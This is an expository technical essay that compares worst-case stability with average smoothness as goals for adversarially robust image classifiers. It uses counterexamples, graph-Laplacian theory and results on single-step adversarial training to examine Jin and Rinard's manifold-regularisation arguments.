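# Worst-case stability and average smoothness as targets for robust classifiers

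## What do stability and smoothness each ask of a classifier?

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and researchers have known for more than a decade that changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice can often make a network put it in the wrong class. A classifier is stable at a given input if no small change to that input alters the predicted class. It is smooth if, on average over typical inputs, its output changes slowly as the input changes. Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to be smooth in the hope of making them stable, and gave three arguments for expecting this to help. The strength of those arguments depends heavily on how stability and smoothness are defined.

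### Scores, labels and small changes

A network classifies an input x by computing a score, a real number f(x), and applying a rule that turns the score into a predicted label. With two classes, the rule can be a threshold, such as predicting "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" otherwise. With more classes, the network computes a score for each and predicts the class with the highest score. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) describes this as rounding a continuous function. The score varies continuously with the input, but the label changes only at the decision boundary, where it switches abruptly from one class to another.

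Whether a change to an input counts as small depends on the norm, the rule for measuring its size. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single value, and the l2 norm is its Euclidean length. The points within distance epsilon of x form the epsilon-ball around x. On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is the l-infinity norm with epsilon = 8/255, about three percent of the range of each colour value. The choice of norm matters because a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values, which this limit allows, has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 radius of 0.5 at which Jin and Rinard test their network. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm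 and the radius as part of the specification of robustness.

An adversarial example for x is a point in the epsilon-ball around x that the network misclassifies. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly. Under attack at 8/255, its robust accuracy, the share of test images for which the attack finds no adversarial example, was 0%. Nobody can search a 3,072-dimensional ball exhaustively, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack may lower it.

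### Stable, and stable and correct

A classifier is epsilon-stable at x if it gives every x' within distance epsilon of x the same label as x, whether or not that label is correct. For example, a classifier that labels every image a cat is epsilon-stable everywhere, for every epsilon, but is wrong on every image that isn't a cat. A classifier is epsilon-robust at x if it gives every x' within that distance the correct label y.

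For labels, a classifier is robust at x exactly when it is both stable and correct there. If every point in the ball around x gets the true label y, then x does too, which means the prediction at x is correct and every other point shares it. Conversely, if x gets the label y and every point in the ball gets the same label as x, then every point gets y. Jin and Rinard build on this split with their central thesis that one can optimise for stability and accuracy separately and obtain robustness as a by-product.

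The definition of stability for scores must allow some change, because a useful score is rarely constant over a ball. A score is epsilon-delta stable at x if it changes by at most delta within distance epsilon of x. Jin and Rinard also state the equivalence for real-valued scores, where it fails as written. Suppose y = 1, and a score counts as robust when it stays within 0.3 of y throughout the ball. A score that equals 0.9 at x and ranges from 0.8 to 1 over the ball is robust, but it does not equal y at x. Adding tolerances fixes this. If the score at x is within a of y and changes by at most b inside the ball, then it is within a + b of y everywhere in the ball.

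Papers use different names for these properties. Yang and colleagues call a classifier "robust" if it is epsilon-stable and "astute" if it is also correct. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) uses "locally robust" to mean epsilon-stable, and Jin and Rinard call a score "epsilon-delta robust" if it is epsilon-delta stable. A reader who applies a theorem from one paper to another therefore has to check which property it concerns.

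In the benchmarks, images of different classes are mostly far enough apart for a classifier to be both stable and correct on them. Yang and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the l-infinity norm, nearly seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. Balls of that radius around two images can meet only if the images are within 0.062 of each other, so a decision boundary can separate the classes without crossing any of the balls.

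### Smoothness along the data manifold

Almost every possible image is noise. The manifold assumption is that natural inputs lie on or near a surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives the example of 698 greyscale pictures of a sculpted face, each made of 4,096 pixels. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary, so the pictures should lie on a three-dimensional surface within the 4,096-dimensional space. Changing the lighting moves a picture along the surface, in a tangential direction, while brightening one pixel on the forehead and darkening its neighbour moves it off the surface.

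The number of dimensions in a real data set is much less certain. Even for the face pictures, the survey's eight estimates ranged from 3.49 to 25.71. Salvatore and colleagues estimated roughly 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the method, for the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class, while the full image space has 3,072. The surface may also consist of separate pieces. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence from Brown and colleagues that images of different classes lie on disconnected manifolds, possibly of different dimensions.

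Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, brought this geometry into training. Their problem was semi-supervised learning, where labelled examples are few and unlabelled ones plentiful. They assumed that two inputs close to each other along the manifold have similar label probabilities, which suggests a preference for scores that change slowly along it. Their measure of how fast a score changes is the integral

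∫ ‖∇ₜf(x)‖² dP(x)

taken over the manifold, where ∇ₜf is the tangential gradient (the gradient of the score along the manifold) and P is the distribution of the data. In words: at each input, take the slope of the score in the steepest direction along the surface, square it, and average over inputs in proportion to how often they occur. This is average smoothness with squared norms and tangential directions only, and a small value means a smooth score. For a differentiable score the integral is zero only if the score is constant on each connected piece of the manifold where there are data.

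Belkin and colleagues added the integral to the training objective as a tangential penalty, alongside an older kind of penalty on the complexity of the score in the whole input space. They kept the older penalty because the problem is ill-posed with the tangential penalty alone when only a sample from the manifold is available, and because the manifold assumption may hold only partly or not at all.

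### Estimating the integral from samples

The integral refers to a manifold and a distribution that nobody knows. A graph gets round this. Treat each of N samples as a node, and join each pair with a weight Wᵢⱼ that falls off with distance, for example along a Gaussian curve of width h. Then compute

(1/N²) Σ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))² Wᵢⱼ

over all pairs. The formula contains no gradient and no labels, so unlabelled data will do. If D is the diagonal matrix that holds each node's total weight, the matrix L = D − W is the graph Laplacian, and the sum over pairs equals 2fᵀLf, with f now standing for the list of scores at the samples.

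This works because, to first order, the difference in score between two nearby samples is about the slope along the line between them times the distance. Both samples lie on the manifold, so over a short distance that line is nearly tangent to it. Squaring the differences and averaging over neighbours on all sides therefore gives approximately the squared tangential gradient times a constant and h², and dividing by h² leaves the squared gradient times that constant. Distant pairs have tiny weights, such as 0.001, so they contribute almost nothing whatever their scores.

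García Trillos and Slepčev (2015), in *A variational approach to the consistency of spectral clustering*, made this rigorous for data that fill a flat region. As N grows and h shrinks, the rescaled sum converges to a constant times the integral of ‖∇f‖²ρ², where ρ is the density of the data. This type of convergence is suited to showing that minimisers of the sum converge to minimisers of the integral. *Convergence of graph Dirichlet energies and graph Laplacians on intersecting manifolds* (2025) gives the corresponding result for a compact manifold and also considers samples from a union of two manifolds.

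The density is squared because the sum runs over pairs of points, and both points must be in the sample. A region with a tenth of the density therefore counts for a hundredth as much per unit of volume, whereas the plain average over the data would give it a tenth. The ordinary graph sum matches the integral of Belkin and colleagues, up to a constant, only when the data are uniform on the manifold, a condition that Jin and Rinard note. Hein, Audibert and von Luxburg analyse a family of corrections in *Graph Laplacians and their convergence on random neighborhood graphs*. One of them restores the plain average by dividing each weight by the square root of the product of the two nodes' total weights.

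There is also a limit to how fast h may shrink as N grows. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, García Trillos and Slepčev require h to stay well above (log N / N)^(1/d), because the graph can become disconnected below that scale. For 50,000 samples (the size of the CIFAR-10 training set) and 20 dimensions, this scale is about 0.66. If the data have an extent of around 1, each neighbourhood then covers a large part of the data set, and there is little reason to trust the first-order approximation.

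### Five differences inside one contrast

Jin and Rinard write that epsilon-stability concerns worst-case behaviour, that manifold regularisation aims for a function that is smooth on average, and that the two are not equivalent in general. This is right, but "worst case versus average" combines five differences, and a method can remove one without removing the other four.

The mean square of the gradient norm can be small even when the gradient is large at a few inputs: if the norm is 0 at 99 inputs and 10 at the hundredth, the mean square is 1. Stability at every input rules out such exceptions. But stability can also be measured as an average. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) defines a classifier's stability as the expected distance from an input to the decision boundary, and robust accuracy is a share of inputs. The worst case in the definition of epsilon-stability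 covers only perturbations of one fixed input.

A gradient also describes only an infinitesimal step, whereas stability must hold over a finite distance, epsilon. A score shaped like a staircase has zero gradient in the middle of a flat section, but if the next jump is half of epsilon away and crosses the decision threshold, the label changes inside the epsilon-ball.

Stability and smoothness also constrain different directions. The epsilon-ball extends in all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, while the smoothness integral covers only the twenty or so that run along the manifold. Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane and the score is x₁ + 100x₂. The tangential gradient is 1 everywhere, yet a step of 0.01 perpendicular to the axis changes the score as much as a step of 1 along it. Some recent work restricts the directions of the perturbations. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing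 for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) draws noise whose covariance is a scaled copy of the neighbouring data's covariance, so it adds almost no noise in off-manifold directions.

Stability also differs from smoothness in that it concerns a classifier's labels rather than its scores. If the decision threshold is zero, dividing the score by 1,000 reduces the mean squared gradient by a factor of a million without changing any prediction. Von Berg and colleagues make this objection to the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, correctly describes that constant as a measure of worst-case sensitivity, but it measures the sensitivity of the score rather than the label.

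The last difference is between the worst perturbation and a random one. If a linear score has 3,072 weights, each plus or minus 1, the worst l-infinity perturbation moves it by 3,072 epsilon, while a perturbation that shifts every value by epsilon up or down at random typically moves it by about 55 epsilon. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues from experience that adversarial perturbations must be a small subset of all perturbations, because otherwise a few draws of random noise would find one. The smoothness integral uses the norm of the gradient, which is the slope in the steepest tangential direction, but the graph sum compares each sample only with the neighbours that happen to be there. The graph sum recovers the steepest slope from an average over directions because a smooth score is nearly linear over short steps.

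### Three arguments for expecting smoothness to help

Jin and Rinard give two theoretical reasons to expect smoothness to help with stability. First, perfect smoothness yields perfect stability, because a perfectly smooth function is constant on the data manifold and a constant function does not change under any perturbation. Second, the two properties converge as epsilon approaches zero, presumably because a differentiable score changes over a vanishingly small step by its gradient times the step, so only the gradient matters.

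Jin and Rinard base their empirical argument on the shortage of data. When samples are sparse, even the nearest neighbours are far apart, so the weights in the graph Laplacian vanish and the samples carry little information about the shape of the manifold. If samples, labelled or not, were dense over the manifold, one could learn a smooth function directly, and Jin and Rinard would expect stability to improve. As support they cite a 2020 comparison of defences by Croce and Hein, in which the four networks with the highest robust accuracy had all trained on an additional set of unlabelled images orders of magnitude larger than the original training set.

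## Does either property imply the other at a fixed epsilon?

Neither property implies the other when smoothness is measured by the squared gradient that Belkin and colleagues penalise, except that in one dimension smoothness limits how far a score can move. For simplicity, we assume that the data fill the whole input space, so every direction is tangential, and we measure distances in the l2 norm.

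Jin and Rinard start from a condition that guarantees stability. If the gradient norm is at most delta/epsilon at every point of the epsilon-ball around x, the score is epsilon-delta stable at x, because along a path of length epsilon it can change by at most epsilon times the largest gradient norm on that path. They then replace the requirement at every point with an average over the data, which no longer guarantees stability. Stability can then fail badly, as an example in three dimensions shows.

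### Spikes that the average misses

Suppose the data are uniformly distributed in the unit cube, and divide the cube into 729 small cubes of side 1/9. The score has a cone-shaped spike at the centre of each small cube, where it falls linearly from 1 at the centre to 0 at distance r, and it is 0 everywhere else. The classifier predicts A where the score exceeds 0.5 and B elsewhere.

Every point in the cube is within about 0.0962 of a grid point, since that is half the diagonal of a small cube. At epsilon = 0.1, every ball therefore contains both the tip of a spike, which is labeled A, and points labeled B, so the classifier isn't stable anywhere.

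It is still very smooth on average. The slope inside a spike is 1/r, so the squared gradient is 1/r². Each spike fills a ball of volume 4.19r³, so it adds 4.19r to the average. All the spikes together add 729 × 4.19 × r, which is about 0.003 when r is 0.000001. Thinner spikes have steeper sides, but their volume shrinks faster than the squared slope grows. Shrinking r can therefore bring the mean squared gradient arbitrarily close to zero, even though no point becomes stable.

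The ramp f = x₁ has a gradient norm of 1 everywhere, so its mean squared gradient is 1, more than 300 times that of the spiked score. With a threshold at 0.5, its label changes only at the plane x₁ = 0.5, so only the 20% of the cube within 0.1 of that plane is unstable. Ranking by average smoothness would put the spiked classifier, which has no stable inputs, far ahead of the ramp, which is stable on 80% of the cube.

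Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the difference either. If B is the correct label throughout the cube, the spiked classifier mislabels about 4 parts in 10¹⁶ of the cube's volume, and a billion random test points would almost certainly miss every spike.

This limits the first of Jin and Rinard's theoretical reasons, that perfect smoothness yields perfect stability. A continuous score whose mean squared gradient is exactly zero is constant on the cube, and therefore stable there. But a value of 0.003, or even a billionth, doesn't guarantee stability anywhere, and training only ever makes the penalty small. Other measures do detect the spikes. The spiked score has a Lipschitz constant of a million, and an average of worst-case slopes, of the kind used in *Functions with average smoothness* (Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich, 2020), would also rule out this failure.

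### Higher powers of the gradient

Squaring the gradient penalises steep slopes more than gentle ones, and a higher power p penalises them more still. In d dimensions, a cone of height 1 and radius r has slope 1/r and a volume proportional to rᵈ, so it adds an amount proportional to rᵈ⁻ᵖ to the average of the p-th power. If p is below d, this amount goes to zero as r does, so narrow spikes add little to the average. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou gave this argument for p = 2 in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* (2009), and El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues extended it to other powers in *Asymptotic behavior of ℓp-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* (2016).

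At p = d, a cone adds the same amount to the mean dth power of the gradient at every radius, but a spike of another shape can add much less. If the region around the spike's tip is divided into shells, each twice as wide as the one inside it, a drop of height s across any one shell adds about a constant times sᵈ. A spike that falls by 1/k in each of k shells therefore adds an amount roughly proportional to k × (1/k)ᵈ, which goes to zero as k grows if d is at least 2. The height of such a spike falls with the logarithm of the distance from its tip. The decrease in the mean is very slow. To bring the mean cubed gradient in the cube down to 0.003, the spikes would need tips with a radius of about 10⁻⁷⁶⁰.

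Once p exceeds d, spikes become expensive, and the narrower they are the more they cost. Morrey's inequality makes this precise. Flores Rios, Calder and Lerman (2019), in *Algorithms for ℓp-based semi-supervised learning on graphs*, state it as

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C (∫ ‖∇f‖ᵖ)^(1/p) |x − y|^(1 − d/p)

for p > d and for points whose distance from each other is at most half the distance from x to the edge of the region. The constant C does not depend on f. If y is within epsilon of x, the right-hand side is at most a fixed number, which serves as delta. So for p > d average smoothness does imply epsilon-delta stability, at every point that isn't too near the edge, provided that the data density is nowhere close to zero (otherwise the average over the data could be small while the integral is large). The label is then stable wherever the score is further than delta from the threshold.

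In one dimension, p = 2 is already enough for average smoothness to limit the worst-case change. If the data are uniform on an interval of length 1, a score with mean squared gradient 1 can change by at most √epsilon over a distance epsilon, or 0.1 when epsilon is 0.01.

For images, the threshold is too high to use in practice. If the data filled the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, the power would have to exceed 3,072. Even if the data lie on a manifold of 20 dimensions, the higher of the rough estimates by Salvatore and colleagues, stability along the manifold would require a power of at least 21. An average of 21st powers depends almost entirely on its largest terms. A region with probability 10⁻¹⁵ and gradient norm 10 adds a million to the average, yet a sample of 50,000 images would almost certainly contain nothing from that region. No one could reliably measure such an average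 or train on it.

Penalising higher derivatives can also exclude spikes. El Alaoui and colleagues note that squared penalties on derivatives up to order l leave only continuous functions if l is greater than d/2, where d is the number of dimensions. In 20 dimensions, this requires penalising derivatives up to the eleventh. *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning on Hypergraphs* (Weihs, Bertozzi and Thorpe, 2025) develops penalties of this type for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two points. Jin and Rinard's networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are already zero wherever they exist.

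### Training that selects spikes

Counterexamples don't arise only when built by hand, because one training method, Laplacian learning, has been proved to produce them. It starts from a few labelled points and many unlabelled ones. Among all scores that match the labels at the labelled points, it picks the one with the smallest graph sum, which is the previous section's weighted sum of squared differences between neighbours.

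Nadler and colleagues studied the limit in which the number of labelled points stays fixed and the number of unlabelled points grows indefinitely. The graph sum then approaches the integral of the squared gradient, weighted by the squared density. In two or more dimensions, that integral can be made arbitrarily close to zero for any labels, because a score can be constant except for a thin spike at each labelled point that matches its label. The learned score therefore takes this shape in the limit. The same happens if the method penalises mismatches with the labels instead of forbidding them, since the spikes match the labels exactly and add almost nothing to the integral.

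We can also see this with a random walk that starts at an unlabelled point and moves between neighbours with probabilities proportional to their edge weights. The point's score equals the average label at the first labelled point the walk reaches. When labelled points are very rare, the walk crosses the whole graph many times before it reaches one. Its starting point then makes almost no difference, so every unlabelled point gets nearly the same score.

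In one test, Nadler and colleagues drew 3,000 points from two round clusters in the plane, one per class, with two labelled points in each. The scores of the unlabelled points were almost all close to zero, and a threshold at zero misclassified 45% of them. A well-chosen threshold gave sensible labels, so the small differences between scores were still informative. In a second test, in 20 dimensions, the error at the best threshold fell slightly as unlabelled points were added and the score flattened. The collapsing score therefore loses its scale and any natural threshold before it loses the ordering of the points.

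With only a few labels, the score has only a few spikes. It is nearly constant elsewhere, so if the threshold is well away from that constant, the predicted label is stable at most inputs. The unstable inputs are the labelled ones whose labels differ from the majority prediction. The classifier gets these right, but changing the input by an arbitrarily small amount returns the prediction to the wrong label. The penalty therefore selects a score with spikes, but too few to make every point of the cube unstable, as the dense array did.

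### Larger p, and what it costs

El Alaoui and colleagues proposed replacing the squares in the graph sum with p-th powers. By their analysis, the learned score has spikes in the limit if p is at most d and is continuous if p is at least d + 1. When p is infinite, the method minimises the largest slope between neighbours and is called Lipschitz learning. *Consistency of Lipschitz learning with infinite unlabeled data and finite labeled data* (2017) proves that Lipschitz learning stays well-posed with any fixed number of labels. Bungert, Calder and Roith give convergence rates in *Uniform Convergence Rates for Lipschitz Learning on Graphs* (2021).

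The spikes vanish at p = infinity, but so does the influence of the data density, because a maximum over all points is the same however often each point occurs. This removes much of the benefit of unlabelled data. El Alaoui and colleagues give an example with two dense regions on a line, separated by a narrow gap that holds few data. The true score is −1 in one region and 1 in the other, so it climbs steeply across the gap. For p = 2, the climb adds little to the penalty because few data lie there, and their bound on the estimation error doesn't depend on the gap's width. For p = infinity, narrowing the gap by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the bound by 100. Both are only upper bounds, but their simulations show the same pattern. They recommend p = d + 1 as the smallest power that avoids spikes, which keeps as much sensitivity to the density as possible.

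Flores Rios and colleagues found that the limit at p = infinity loses its dependence on the density when the graph joins all points within a fixed distance. If the graph instead joins two points whenever either is among the other's k nearest neighbours, the limit retains a term that depends on the density.

The condition p > d is not sufficient on its own. El Alaoui and colleagues derived it by letting the number of points N go to infinity before shrinking the graph's length scale h, so a further requirement doesn't appear in their derivation. Slepčev and Thorpe (2017), in *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning*, let both change together. A spike can consist of a single point with score 1 among neighbours with score 0, and its penalty is proportional to 1/(N hᵖ). If h shrinks so slowly that N hᵖ grows without limit, this penalty goes to zero and the spikes return,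 even for p > d. So h must be well below N^(−1/p), but well above the scale from the previous section below which the graph can become disconnected.

Sometimes no h meets both requirements at a realistic sample size. For 50,000 points in 20 dimensions, the lower scale is about 0.66 and the upper scale with p = 21 is about 0.60, so no h lies between them. These scales are for very large N and leave out constant factors, so the comparison is rough. Slepčev and Thorpe also propose a corrected method, which imposes each label on a small neighbourhood of points instead of a single point. It needs p > d, but h can shrink as slowly as one likes.

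Moderately higher powers can help in practice even where the theory gives no guarantee. Livne (2026) tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in *A Near-Linear-Time Solver for Graph p-Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning*. With one labelled image per digit, accuracy was 36% for p = 2 and 64% for p = 3, but the advantage had disappeared by five labels per digit. Handwritten digits surely vary in more than two ways, so p = 3 presumably lies below the threshold.

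### How many labels prevent the collapse

All the results so far hold the number of labels fixed. In *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates*, Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe (2020) let it grow for ordinary Laplacian learning (p = 2). They found that the score collapses to a constant with spikes when the label rate, the labelled share of the points, is far below h². When the rate is far above h², the score approaches a sensible limit that matches the labels continuously.

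If a share b of the points has labels, a random walk takes about 1/b steps to reach one. Each step is about h long, so the walk covers a distance of about h/√b. The score is a local average of labels only if this distance is small, which is why b must be much larger than h². For h = 0.1 and one label per 10,000 points, the distance is 10, far more than the width of a unit square. For one label per four points, it is 0.2.

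For general p, Calder and colleagues prove that the collapse occurs at label rates far below hᵖ, but they leave open whether higher rates always prevent it. They also show an intermediate case with 100,000 points on a square and 1,000 labels, where the score is no longer constant but still has visible spikes at the labelled points.

This collapse is not a concern in ordinary supervised training, where every training image has a label. It matters more for Jin and Rinard's suggestion that dense unlabelled samples would let one learn a smooth function directly. If the unlabelled data grow while the labelled set stays fixed, and the penalty is the squared gradient in two or more dimensions, the smoothest function that fits the labels is nearly constant, with spikes at the labelled points.

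### Wrong labels as a source of many spikes

Fully labelled data can still produce many spikes if some labels are wrong. Large networks can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict well on new inputs. *Mind the spikes* (2023) shows that this is possible even in a small, fixed number of dimensions, with estimators that add narrow spikes at the noisy points to a smooth function. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) proves that certain rules of this type are close to optimal on average, but that the points they misclassify come arbitrarily close to every input as the sample grows. *Fit without fear* (2021) compares the small regions of wrong predictions around noisy points to raisins in bread.

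The spiked cube example has a counterpart in which mislabelled training points replace the grid. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) gives a bound that holds for every classifier that fits the training labels. Suppose K balls of radius epsilon/2 cover the data, and a random share q of the labels is wrong. Once the sample size exceeds roughly K/q, up to a logarithmic factor, enough of the well-filled balls contain a mislabelled training point that probably at least a quarter of all inputs lie within epsilon of a point the classifier gets wrong.

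This bound is a weak explanation for images because K grows exponentially with the dimension. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that MNIST would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ samples at epsilon = 0.2, whereas experiments show the harm from wrong labels with 50,000. A better proof can't close the gap without further assumptions. For data spread over a sphere in d dimensions, they show that some classifier can fit 1.01ᵈ noisy samples and still be robust at almost every input. For d = 3,072, that is about 2 × 10¹³ samples. So in high dimensions, wrong labels don't by themselves force a classifier to be unstable at most inputs. The explanation for real networks must involve which functions training tends to find among the many that fit the data.

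### Stable scores that are not smooth

Worst-case stability at a fixed epsilon does not imply average smoothness either. On the interval from 0 to 1, let f(x) = 0.05 sin(1000x). This score always lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so no step can change it by more than 0.1, and it is epsilon-delta stable with delta = 0.1 at every input and for every epsilon. Its derivative is 50 cos(1000x), whose square averages about 1,250, and raising the frequency makes that average arbitrarily large. If we add 1 to the score and set the threshold at 0, the classifier gives every input the same label, so its labels are perfectly stable even though its mean squared gradient is still about 1,250.

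Rescaling a score changes its smoothness but not its labels, so the two properties can differ even without oscillation. The earlier ramp can be written as x₁ − 0.5 with a threshold at zero. Multiplying it by 0.01 lowers its mean squared gradient from 1 to 0.0001, below that of the spiked score, but the same 20% of inputs remain unstable at epsilon = 0.1. The mean squared gradient is therefore uninformative about labels unless something fixes the score's scale. In training, the loss on the labelled examples partly fixes it, for instance by penalising scores far from their targets of 1 or −1. Laplacian learning fixes the scale only at the labelled points, so its other scores can shrink towards a constant and still give sensible labels with the right threshold.

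A weaker form of the converse holds. For any two-class classifier, we can define a score as the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, capped at plus or minus epsilon and divided by epsilon. This score gives the same labels as the classifier away from the boundary. Its slope is at most 1/epsilon, and the slope is zero at inputs further than epsilon from the boundary. The mean squared gradient is therefore at most the boundary mass divided by epsilon squared, where the boundary mass is the probability that an input lies within epsilon of a point with a different predicted label. If the classifier is epsilon-stable at all inputs that occur, the boundary mass is zero and the score is perfectly smooth on the data. So a stable classifier always has some smooth score with the same labels, but the network may compute a different one.

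## Do the two coincide for a smooth score as epsilon shrinks?

For a fixed, smooth score, stability averaged over the data becomes average smoothness as epsilon shrinks, but stability at every input does not. Jin and Rinard's second theoretical reason, that the two properties converge as epsilon approaches zero, is therefore only half right. It also concerns one score at a time, whereas training selects among many scores at a fixed epsilon, usually 8/255, and trained networks are far from linear over steps of that size.

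### The first-order expansion

Suppose the score f has second derivatives, and let M be the largest absolute second derivative along any straight line from x, with distance measured in the chosen norm. At distance t from x, the slope along the line differs from the slope at x by at most Mt. Over a step of length ε, these differences add up to at most Mε²/2, so the score changes by ε times the slope at x, to within that amount. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) derives the same kind of bound for the loss that a network is trained to minimise.

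The slope at x is greatest in one particular direction, where it equals the dual norm of the gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖\*. For l2 perturbations this is the gradient's ordinary length. For l-infinity perturbations it is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, the best first-order perturbation in that case moves every pixel value by the full epsilon, up or down according to the sign of its partial derivative. The largest change in the score within epsilon of x therefore lies between

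ε‖∇f(x)‖\* − Mε²/2 and ε‖∇f(x)‖\* + Mε²/2.

The choice of norm affects both the first-order term and the error. On CIFAR-10, the l1 norm of a gradient can be up to 55 times its l2 norm (the square root of 3,072). The error can also be large even when the perturbation is too small to see. A change of 8/255 in every value has an l2 length of 1.74, so if the second derivative along any line, measured in the l2 norm, is at most M₂, the error can reach about 1.5 M₂.

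### Mean, root mean square and maximum

Dividing by epsilon shows that the largest change per unit of epsilon differs from ‖∇f(x)‖\* by at most Mε/2. This bound is the same at every input, so it also holds when we combine the values across inputs into a single number. In the earlier example of 100 inputs, the gradient norm is 0 at 99 of them and 10 at the last. We also assume that the score is no steeper anywhere else.

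| How one combines the inputs | Limit as epsilon approaches zero | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average gradient norm | 0.1 |
| Root mean square | Square root of the mean squared gradient norm | 1 |
| Maximum over all possible inputs | Lipschitz constant | 10 |

The square of the middle value is Belkin and colleagues' smoothness measure if perturbations are measured in the l2 norm and the data fill the input space. Jin and Rinard's claim is correct for instability averaged over the data in this way.

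Stability at every input depends on the maximum, and shrinking epsilon doesn't bring the maximum closer to the averages. At epsilon = 0.001, the three values correspond to changes of about 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. At epsilon = 0.000001, all three changes are a thousand times smaller, but the largest is still ten times the root mean square.

If delta stays fixed, every continuous score becomes stable at a given input as epsilon shrinks. With delta at 0.1, even the previous section's spiked score, with its slope of a million, is epsilon-delta stable everywhere at epsilon = 10⁻⁷. The limit distinguishes between scores only if delta shrinks with epsilon, say delta = Kε. A score is then stable at x for all small enough epsilon if its gradient norm there is below K, and unstable if the norm is above K. Stability at every input therefore requires a Lipschitz constant of at most K.

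### The order of limits

The error term contains M, which varies from score to score. Every score with bounded second derivatives has some epsilon below which the expansion is accurate, but no single epsilon works for all scores. In the convergence argument, the score is fixed while epsilon shrinks, but training uses a fixed epsilon and searches through scores, including very curved ones.

The score f(x) = 1 − cos(100x) has zero gradient at x = 0, so to first order a small step from there doesn't change it. But at a distance of 8/255, or about 0.0314, 100x is almost exactly π, and the score has risen from 0 to about 2, its maximum. Here M is 10,000, so the bound on the first-order error at that distance is about 4.9. The first-order estimate is accurate to within 0.01 only up to a distance of about 0.0014, roughly a third of 1/255.

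If the data are spread evenly along the line, this score's mean squared gradient is about 5,000, so it isn't smooth on average. But suppose the training inputs all lie at multiples of 2π/100, about 0.063 apart. The gradient is zero at every training input, so a smoothness penalty computed there is also zero, yet every training input is unstable at 8/255.

The gradient dominates the change in the score only while epsilon is well below 2‖∇f(x)‖\*/M. If training reduces the gradient without changing M, it also shrinks the range of epsilon over which the gradient is guaranteed to dominate.

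The same difficulty affects a well-known link between adversarial training and gradient penalties. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, recount Finlay and Oberman's observation that, for very small epsilon, training on the worst perturbation is like adding epsilon times the average dual norm of the loss gradient to the ordinary loss. They point out that such an asymptotic relation doesn't establish how the minimisers of the two objectives are related. The objectives may agree in the limit for each fixed network and still be minimised by different networks at any given epsilon.

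If a single constant M bounds the second derivatives of every candidate network's loss, the two objectives differ by at most Mε²/2 for every candidate. The network that minimises one objective therefore comes within Mε² of the minimum of the other.

### The collapse of single-step training

Researchers encountered this problem when they tried to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. For each batch of images, adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation within epsilon. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that increase the loss, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves back into the epsilon-ball whenever a step leaves it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, changing every pixel value by epsilon according to the sign of the gradient at x. This finds the worst perturbation if the loss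 is linear over the ball. Training with FGSM therefore applies the small-epsilon formula at an epsilon of 8/255.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM at large epsilon had no robustness to PGD. In the comparison that Jin and Rinard reprint, the FGSM-trained network had 90.3% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and 0.0% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The PGD-trained network had 87.3% and 45.8%, respectively. At smaller epsilon, Madry and colleagues found that the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to produce nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

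Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked this failure in a CIFAR-10 network during FGSM training at 8/255. For about 23 epochs (passes through the training data), the method worked, and the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Then, within an epoch, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its epsilon-ball, which is 1 if the loss is linear there, fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Training had made the network resist the perturbation that the first-order approximation predicts is worst, without making it stable.

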